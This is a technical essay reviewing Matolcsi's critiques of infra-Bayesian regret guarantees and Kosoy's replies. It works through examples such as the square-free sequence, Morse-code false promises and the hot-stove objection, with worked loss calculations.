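The guarantee limits only the total loss. It doesn't say which actions the agent takes. To see how much this matters, consider the losses in Matolcsi's infra-Bayesian examples. Observation 1 costs 10 and observation 0 costs nothing, while action Y costs 1 and action X costs nothing. The environment is oblivious, so the agent should always play X. If a share $s$ of the observations are 1s and the agent plays Y on a share $y$ of its turns (both weighted by the discount rate), its loss is $10s+y$, and the guarantee becomes

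$$y\;\le\;V(\Theta)-10s+R(\pi,\Theta,L_\gamma).$$

When the environment causes less loss than the worst case, the guarantee therefore allows the agent to make up the difference with avoidable losses. If the loss from the observations is at least 1 per turn lower than the law allows for, the guarantee permits the agent to play Y on every turn.

### The alternating sequence again

Matolcsi first returns to the policy that plays Y until the observations depart from the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, now with a hypothesis class of infra-bandits. In the environment where the observations always follow this sequence, the policy loses 6 per turn, 5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y.

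The guarantee doesn't help here. The probability of a 1 in this environment is 0 on some turns and 1 on others, so the environment obeys only the infra-bandit that puts no constraints on Murphy. The best worst-case loss under that infra-bandit is 10, well above 6.

A weak guarantee does not prove that the policy has low regret, so Matolcsi checks this directly. Suppose that a law lets Murphy choose any probability of a 1 between $a$ and $b$, whatever the agent does. If $b$ is below 99%, the pattern is unlikely to last, because every second observation has to be a 1. The expected loss from playing Y is at most

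$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}0.99^k\big(\gamma^{2k}+\gamma^{2k+1}\big)=\frac{1-\gamma^2}{1-0.99\,\gamma^2},$$

which goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1. If $b$ is above 99%, Murphy could keep the pattern going for a long time but has no reason to. The agent would lose 6 per turn, whereas Murphy can make it lose at least 9.9 by showing 1s as often as possible. The policy therefore has low regret in both cases, although it plays the worse action forever in the alternating environment.

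The 99% line is used only for convenience. Murphy loses 10 by replacing a 1 with a 0, and gains at most about 2.2 from later losses from Y by keeping the pattern going. So for any $b$, Murphy does best by giving 1 its highest allowed probability on every turn. Murphy then acts as an ordinary bandit, and the regret stays below $2.16\,(1-\gamma)$, as in the classical example.

The argument holds only for laws that treat both actions alike. Suppose a law keeps the probability of a 1 at or below 10% after X but leaves it free after Y. Always playing X guarantees a loss of at most 1 per turn. Murphy can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 forever against Matolcsi's policy and keep the agent playing Y at a loss of 6 per turn. The regret is about 5 per turn, so the policy does not learn the class of all infra-bandits.

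A small change to the agent's policy seems to restore the example. While the pattern lasts, the agent tries X on some of the turns that should show a 1, less and less often but without ever stopping. After the first departure from the pattern, it switches to the standard policy for learning infra-bandits. If a law keeps the probability of a 1 below 100% for at least one action, the pattern breaks after a vanishing share of the agent's life, and the agent follows the standard policy for the rest. If the law does so for neither action, the best worst-case loss is 10, so a loss of 6 creates no regret. In the truly alternating environment, the trials of X show the expected 1s, so the agent keeps playing Y almost all the time.

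### The square-free sequence

A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. The square-free sequence has a 1 at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on, and a 0 at all other positions, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. The share of 1s tends to $6/\pi^2$, or about 60.8%.

A classical agent whose hypothesis class is the finite-state communicating POMDPs could follow a policy that plays Y as long as the observations match the square-free sequence. While the agent keeps playing Y, a model with finitely many states can give positive probability to an infinite sequence only if the sequence ends in a repeating cycle. The square-free sequence never does, so under every model in the class the match ends with probability 1, and the policy's regret goes to zero. But if the real sequence is the square-free one, the policy plays Y forever and, with the losses above, loses 7.08 per turn instead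 of 6.08.

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the whole sequence. Matolcsi gives it the law "every fourth and ninth bit is 0", which requires a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leaves the other positions open. Murphy can then show a 1 on

$$1-\tfrac14-\tfrac19+\tfrac1{36}=\tfrac23$$

of all turns, so the best worst-case loss is 6.67.

Murphy can cause a higher loss against a policy with the failure mode. To produce the square-free sequence, Murphy has to give up some of the 1s that the law allows, which lowers the agent's loss by 0.59 per turn. But the sequence also makes the agent play Y, which adds 1 per turn. The agent's loss rises from 6.67 to 7.08, a regret of about 0.41 under this law. Because this regret persists however long the agent lives, a policy that learns the class can't have the failure mode.

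This depends on the law being precise enough. If the agent knows only that every fourth bit is 0, Murphy can show a 1 on 75% of turns. Using the square-free sequence would then lose Murphy 1.42 per turn and gain him only 1, so he has no reason to use it, and the failure mode remains possible.

Even the more precise law does not ensure that the agent plays X. It leaves 0.59 per turn to waste, so the agent may still play Y on up to 59% of its turns. Laws that cover more squares reduce this share, but they have to keep track of much longer cycles:

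| Positions that must be 0 | Length of the cycle | Turns on which Murphy can show a 1 | Turns on which the agent may play Y in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 66.7% | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 64.0% | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 62.7% | 19% |

If the class contains all the laws in this series, the permitted share falls to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1, even though no single law fully describes the sequence. A classical class of finite-state models does not guarantee this, however many models it contains.

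Matolcsi calls the law for 4 and 9 a communicating infra-POMDP. Strictly speaking it isn't one, since Murphy can forever avoid the states that show a 1. This does not affect the example, because always playing X has zero regret under every law in the series, so an agent can learn them together.

### Guessing bits

In April 2023 Matolcsi gave a simpler version of the example in a short explanation of infra-Bayesianism. In this version, the agent guesses each bit of the square-free sequence before seeing it and is penalized for each wrong guess. A classical agent that has learned all finite-state models may still guess 0 at every square-free position and 1 everywhere else. It would then be wrong every time, even after seeing millions of bits in which every fourth one was 0.

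The infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are finite-state machines in which each state requires a 0, requires a 1 or leaves the bit to Murphy. Under one hypothesis, every fourth bit is 0. If that hypothesis holds, an agent that always guesses 0 is right at least a quarter of the time, whatever Murphy does. So any agent that learns the class of hypotheses must eventually get at least about 25% of the bits right in a sequence that fits this one, which rules out the policy that is always wrong.

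Guessing at random would not improve on 25%. In the definition of a law, Murphy picks the distribution of the next state after the agent has acted, so Murphy can respond even to a guess made by coin flip. Matolcsi's explanation fits this reading, because he treats a successful random guess as evidence that something constrains Murphy. If Murphy had to choose the bit before seeing the guess, the agent could be right at least 62.5% of the time by guessing 0 on every fourth bit and flipping a coin on the others.

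The difference affects which policies the guarantee excludes. Matolcsi points out that the agent may still guess 1 every time. It would get every fourth bit wrong but would still be right 60.8% of the time on the square-free sequence, which is far above 25% but just below 62.5%. Adding laws for 9, 25 and the other squares wouldn't exclude this policy either, because the share of correct guesses they guarantee rises only towards 39.2%.

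Matolcsi was "only moderately satisfied" with this result and would have found it more natural to prove that the agent learns the fourth bits themselves. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that the agent's overall performance is what ultimately matters, which Matolcsi accepted as a fair point. Kosoy also argued that the agent shouldn't be expected to guess every fourth bit correctly, because a wrong guess there might make other bits easier to guess. The connection could be physical, or it could be purely logical, as when something in the environment predicts the agent's behaviour.

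This reply is convincing for the class of laws in the example. "Every fourth bit is 0" allows the other bits to depend on the agent's guesses, so an agent that knows only this law can't rule out that a deliberate mistake would help. The reply is less convincing if the agent knows that its guesses have no effect on the sequence. A wrong guess on a fourth bit then brings only a loss, and the guarantee permits it only because it doesn't apply to individual guesses.

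### False promises in Morse code

All of these failures concern policies that have low regret but may be far from optimal, while Matolcsi's last example concerns optimal policies, first in the classical theory. The losses are the same as before, and the environment is again oblivious, but the agent isn't certain that it is. The observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000, it will get 1,000 turns of observation 0. The agent complies, but the promise is false. The agent then receives an apology and an offer of 10,000 good turns for playing Y until turn 10,000, and so on.

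Whether the agent keeps falling for this depends on its prior. Matolcsi supposes that for each $n$ the prior includes a hypothesis that such messages continue until turn $10^n$, when the promise is kept. He also supposes that the messages are very unlikely under every other hypothesis. After a few repetitions, an agent with this prior assigns a probability of at least one half to the current promise being kept.

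None of these hypotheses contains a trap. Each promise concerns a fixed number of turns, which becomes negligible as the agent's lifespan grows, so the class is learnable. But the environment that always breaks its promises is not in the class.

At turn $t$, the agent compares a loss of 1 now with a saving of 10 at about turn $10t$. The saving has a probability of at least one half, and the discount over the intervening $9t$ turns multiplies its value by $\gamma^{9t}$. The agent therefore plays Y as long as

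$$5\,\gamma^{9t}>1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad t<\frac{\ln 5}{9\ln(1/\gamma)}\approx\frac{0.18}{1-\gamma}.$$

(The post has the last inequality backwards.) The extra loss over this period is $1-5^{-1/9}$, or about 0.16, and it does not shrink as $\gamma$ goes to 1. The failure is real, but it lasts for about 18% of the agent's effective lifespan, which does not support the post's statement that the agent plays Y "for most of its life". A faster series of promises would support it. If the reward for playing Y at turn $t$ were due at turn $2t$, then by the same calculation the agent would play Y for about $1.6/(1-\gamma)$ turns, with a regret of 0.8.

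The same trick can fool an infra-Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose its prior favours laws that force Murphy both to send the messages and to keep the promises, and gives very little weight to any other law that forces him to send the messages. An unconstrained Murphy would have shown a 1 wherever the code has a 0, so the agent concludes that Murphy is forced to send the messages, and therefore also to keep the promise, and it plays Y.

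Matolcsi thinks a prior that favours simple laws might remove the problem. Such a prior might equally remove it in the classical theory, where Solomonoff induction is already known to learn that every even bit is 0.

The two agents differ in what has to be added to their priors to protect them. The classical guarantee applies only if the class contains the deceptive environment, with its whole sequence of messages. For the infra-Bayesian agent, one true but incomplete law is enough, provided that the class remains learnable and the law has some prior probability. Since the deception adds 0.16 to the agent's loss and each 1 adds 10, the law has to cap the share of 1s at less than 1.6 percentage points above the actual share. An agent with a long enough lifespan could not then lose 0.16 to false promises, because its total loss would exceed what the guarantee allows.

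## The hot-stove objection and Kosoy's replies

Infra-Bayesianism started from the idea that an agent should be able to learn a simple regularity without modelling the rest of the world. The example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* is a hot stove. People who have burned their hands on it stop touching it, however little they know about everything else. Matolcsi objects that infra-Bayesian agents have no such guarantee. Even after learning that the stove always burns, an agent may lose its guarantee of avoiding it because too many unexplained good things happen.

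Matolcsi illustrates this with a story about an agent that expects Murphy to make everything it can't explain go badly. At first that is what happens, as it is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to lure it to the stove and keeps away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so they can't just be a trick. The agent has no plan for such luck and decides that it "might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove".

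### Why good luck removes the guarantee

Suppose that touching the stove gives a loss of 1 per turn and everything else gives a loss between 0 and 10. The agent has learned one law, that the stove always burns and anything else may happen. By never touching the stove, it can guarantee a loss of at most 10 per turn.

As with action Y in the earlier examples, the guarantee limits only the total loss. If everything else really does cause a loss of 10 per turn, an agent that has learned the law can't keep touching the stove. If everything else causes a loss of only 4, the agent can touch the stove every turn, lose 1 more each time, and still lose only half of what the law allows. These figures are averages over a lifetime, so the good luck has to last, and a single coin is not enough.

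Some policies behave this way and still have low regret. One such agent touches the stove on its first turn, and on any later turn when the average loss from everything else so far is 9 or less. To make it touch the stove on turn $n$, Murphy must already have given up a loss of at least $n-1$, while the burns through turn $n$ add a loss of at most $n$. Murphy therefore gains at most 1 over the agent's whole life, and the regret is at most $1-\gamma$. If the loss from everything else is 4 per turn, this agent burns its hand on every turn.

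Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because the problem arises only when no law in the agent's class explains the good luck. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't expect the worst of everything, since it may learn, for example, a law that limits its chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds. If it also has a law by which the loss from everything else is at most 4.5 per turn, and the actual loss is 4, it can touch the stove on no more than half of its turns. It remains unclear which laws could explain all good events closely enough. A classical agent with no fully correct hypothesis has no guarantee about the stove, whether or not it has good luck.

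### Laws that cap the average loss

The best remedy Matolcsi had heard of is to add laws under which the stove always burns and the average loss from everything else is at most $c$ per turn, for many values of $c$. If the other losses are 4 and there is a law for $c=4.1$, the agent could touch the stove on at most a tenth of its turns. It would attribute its good luck to a general limit on Murphy. Matolcsi doubts that this works, because the law has to specify the averaging period.

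One option is a law with a fixed period, such as one that requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns. But good and bad runs may keep getting longer. Suppose they double in length, with a loss per turn of 0 for one turn, 10 for the next two, 0 for the next four, 10 for the next eight and so on. The bad run that ends on turn 255 lasts for 128 turns, which breaks the law for 100 turns, and later runs break the laws for every longer period. The agent is left with the law that allows a loss of 10 per turn. Its actual loss is only about 5 per turn, so it may touch the stove any number of times.

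The other option is to cap the loss over the agent's whole life, weighted by its discount rate $\gamma$. Matolcsi objects that laws must not contain $\gamma$, because learnability requires the hypotheses to stay the same as the lifespan grows. The example is a law under which the stove can burn the agent at most $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$ times, after which it turns things to gold. At $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 50 burns in a lifespan of about 100 turns.

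To test this law, the agent has to spend about 39% of its discounted lifetime being burned. It gains nothing from those burns if the law is false, but if the law is true and it never runs the test, it misses the gold for the other 61%. Neither share shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no family of policies has vanishing regret in both cases. By contrast, a test with a fixed limit of 10,000 burns would take up only 1% of a lifespan of a million turns.

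A cap on lifetime loss doesn't destroy learnability, although the gold example shows that some laws containing $\gamma$ do. An agent that never touches the stove has zero regret under every law of this kind, so it can learn them all together. The cap also doesn't have to depend on the agent's own $\gamma$. A law can require the discounted average of the other losses to be at most $c$ at every discount rate above some fixed value. When the runs double in length, this average stays between 4.97 and 5.03 for long lifespans, so a cap of 5.05 would hold and limit touching the stove to less than a tenth of all turns.

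This seems to be a third way to write an average-loss law, where Matolcsi saw only two. It is only a partial answer, because such a law has to keep track of the whole past, and Kosoy's learnability theorem covers only laws with finitely many states. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent could learn these caps together with a rich class of other laws.

### Exploration and the choice of prior

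Kosoy replied in the comments that Matolcsi had misinterpreted the agent's behaviour. The agent might touch the stove to explore, by testing hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, and learning is impossible without such tests. Kosoy added that the example of a hot stove predisposes the reader to see the behaviour as a mistake. Early experiments with chemicals may have looked just as foolish, but they led to fertilizers, medicines and plastics.

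The same comment addressed the doubt at the end of Matolcsi's post. Matolcsi had concluded that the agent probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed laws, and was sceptical about finding a class detailed enough that still fits into an agent smaller than its environment. Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and tractable. The bounded Solomonoff prior, which covers only programs that run within set resource limits, almost qualifies.

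Roughly speaking, this prior is intractable because P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. More precisely, the obstacle seems related to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A short program can use such a function to turn a secret number into a sequence that looks random, and no efficient learner can recover the program from the sequence. Kosoy considers this reason very complicated and thinks it might easily fail to apply to some variation of the prior.

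Kosoy's other evidence is deep learning, in which simple algorithms have powerful abilities across many domains. Kosoy argued that there is very likely a mathematical reason for this, probably in the form of such a prior. An agent could also consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, an approach called Turing RL. People seem to do this effectively.

The success of deep learning is good evidence that a tractable method can cope with a rich world, but weaker evidence for a tractable prior over laws, because planning against Murphy can itself be hard. Kosoy and Pathak later found that even some simple infra-Bayesian bandit problems are NP-hard.

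### Robustly optimal policies

Matolcsi answered that the agent in the stove example has already finished exploring, because it has seen the stove burn its hand many times. He accepts that every agent has to explore and will sometimes burn itself. It still seemed weird to him that the weather could remove the guarantee about a stove the agent already understands, though he allowed that this might be unavoidable. He is right to separate this problem from exploration, because low regret permits an agent to touch the stove on every turn, while exploration takes up a vanishing share of a long life.

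Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm with such a bound wouldn't do so without a reason. Kosoy gave the example of UCB, a standard bandit method. An algorithm like this occasionally picks a hypothesis that seems plausible given the observations and follows the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied that doing so was beneficial.

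This assumes that the optimal policy is reasonable. Suppose the law is again that the stove burns and anything else may happen. A policy that touches the stove only in good times can then be as optimal as one that never touches it, because Murphy never allows good times.

Kosoy therefore suggested a standard strictly stronger than low regret. The agent would have to converge to the "robustly optimal" policy for the true law, or for laws closer and closer to it. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise is added to the law. With noise, good times have some probability whatever Murphy does, so touching the stove in good times raises the expected loss. The idea resembles a game theory equilibrium in which players allow for one another's mistakes. Kosoy conjectured that a robust version of the Bayes-optimal policy would meet this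 standard whenever possible.

In a further comment, Kosoy withdrew the proposal. An environment can obey two laws at once, one of them more precise than the other, and in general no policy is optimal for both. One could instead ask the agent to converge to the robustly optimal policy for some more precise version of a true law, and require low regret separately. Kosoy tested this on a small example:

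| | Loss |
|---|---|
| Observation p | 0 |
| Observation q | 1 |
| Action a | 0 |
| Action b | 0.1 |

If the agent knows nothing, Murphy can show q on every turn, and always playing a is the only robustly optimal policy. But it is also optimal to play b after each p and a otherwise. Murphy would have to give up a loss of 1 to make the agent lose 0.1, so he never shows p. (The agent has to return to a after the next q. If a single p made it play b forever, a patient Murphy would gladly show one.)

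Under a more precise law, this second policy can be robustly optimal. For example, playing b after a p might ensure another p, while playing a would let Murphy show q. The agent then accepts a loss of 0.1 to avoid a loss of 1. The weaker requirement therefore doesn't exclude the second policy, even in a world where b has no effect on the observations. An agent with this policy behaves as it does with the stove, taking a pointless loss whenever things go unexpectedly well.

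The difficulty disappears if the agent knows that the environment is oblivious. Always playing *a* is then the only robustly optimal policy, both for this law and for every more precise version of it. But in an infra-POMDP, Murphy sees the state and the agent's action before choosing what happens next. To express the new law, Kosoy would have to restrict what Murphy sees, and was not sure that the robustness requirement would then be consistent. Kosoy guessed that it would be consistent only if the agent could make random choices that Murphy certainly can't observe.

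### The conflict with Newcomb's problem

Hiding choices from Murphy creates another problem. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gives the agent $1 more than taking only the closed one, whatever the predictor has put in the closed box. Leaving the open box is therefore a dominated action, like touching the stove. But if the predictor is always right, an agent that leaves the open box gets $10, while an agent that takes both gets $1.

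An infra-Bayesian agent can learn to leave the open box because Murphy knows its policy and can act as the predictor. If the agent's choices depended on randomness hidden from Murphy, this would fail or need a more complicated mechanism. A general rule against dominated actions would also forbid leaving the open box, which is the better choice.

Kosoy suggested that sufficiently advanced agents might have to be "superrational" even in large populations, each choosing as if similar agents will choose the same way. Superrational agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperating is a dominated action, meaning that each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If advanced agents should behave like this, nobody can or should require them to avoid dominated actions.

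Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never fully learn that the stove always burns. With a rich enough prior, touching the stove might always have some benefit elsewhere, just as a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess. Only a perfect model of the environment would rule out such a benefit, and an agent with such a model would never be pleasantly surprised.

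This is a good reason to test the stove occasionally, but not to touch it on every turn for as long as the good luck lasts, which low regret also permits. Kosoy's earlier point about natural algorithms is a better answer to the constant touching. Turning that point into a guarantee would require a condition that excludes this behaviour without also excluding the right choice in Newcomb's problem.

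### What counts as a result

In his less technical companion review, Matolcsi complained more broadly that infra-Bayesianism had produced many definitions and some conjectures, but very few useful properties that researchers could prove for its agents and not for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent based on Solomonoff induction. He accepted that the theory handles environments outside the hypothesis class better than classical theory does, but found it unclear how large the improvement was and very unclear how to build on it. Like AIXI, an infra-Bayesian agent meant to handle many situations needs a large prior, which makes learning slow.

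Matolcsi did not find the lack of results surprising, since the problems are hard and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years. He advised new researchers to try their own approach before studying the theory. He recommended that those mainly interested in environments outside the hypothesis class spend less time on their own approach first, because infra-Bayesianism might have real insights there.

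Matolcsi also questions whether guarantees for ideal agents matter in practice. He doubts that a better theory of ideal decision-making would have helped British generals predict Napoleon, and expects the first transformative AI to be, like Napoleon, a collection of heuristics. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy thinks the theory will still give useful insights into real systems if people treat those systems as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. Matolcsi separately objects that the "monotonicity principle" makes some infra-Bayesian agents act as if no event had negative value.

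In the comments on the review, a reader argued that the theory solves Newcomb's problem only because its creators built in the answer. They had given infinite reward to cases where the prediction is wrong, so that Murphy would avoid them. Kosoy replied that a newer formulation doesn't need this device, and that the important question is what an agent can learn. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches the optimal reward in some repeated games of this type where a classical reinforcement learner doesn't, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do after observations that can't occur. Kosoy argued that nobody should expect more, because an agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis.

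Kosoy acknowledged that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was a standard for agents to meet and not yet a concrete algorithm. A version of Exp3 could meet the standard by blind trial and error over whole policies, but it would not exploit regularities in the world, which is the goal. Kosoy cited work by Tian and colleagues and a forthcoming paper on bandits as evidence that better algorithms exist for natural classes of laws.

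The discussion continued in April 2023, after the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for an explanation of the theory's major definitions and results. Matolcsi wrote that he didn't know of many major results, and that one branch of the theory had produced none so far. Kosoy called the remark about that branch unfair because the original article on it contains theorems.

Matolcsi conceded that he might have been somewhat unfair, and distinguished "internal" results, which are about a theory's own objects, from "external" ones, which answer questions that people had asked before the theory existed. In complex analysis, Cauchy's integral formula is internal and the proof of the prime number theorem is external. Matolcsi accepted that internal results are a necessary first step. Of the results Kosoy had listed, he counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the others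 as internal. He thought people overestimated the number of external results. For example, one group of young researchers had asked him whether they could combine several competing scientific theories into a single infra-Bayesian model.

Kosoy partly agreed but replied that whether a result counts as internal depends on the original question. To somebody who cares only about prime numbers, most of complex analysis is internal. For Kosoy, the original question is how to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to be part of that theory. Kosoy agreed that the results on bandits are useful only as very simple models, but said they may be necessary steps towards stronger regret bounds. A strong enough bound could be substantial evidence that an algorithm is close to artificial general intelligence, and it would be odd to call that result internal.

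Another reader asked whether ordinary Bayesian agents wouldn't do better than paranoid infra-Bayesian ones when nothing in the world is hostile. Matolcsi answered that Kosoy would probably say Bayesianism isn't really an option, since nobody has hypotheses that fully describe the world. He agreed that infra-Bayesianism is unnecessarily paranoid, and suspected that its laws would also need an infeasible amount of detail to work well.

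Appel and Kosoy's improved bound for games that Tian and colleagues had studied for other reasons is at least one later result that is external by Matolcsi's own test. But the bound is about how fast an agent learns, while the hot-stove objection is about how well an agent behaves when its laws leave much of the world unexplained.
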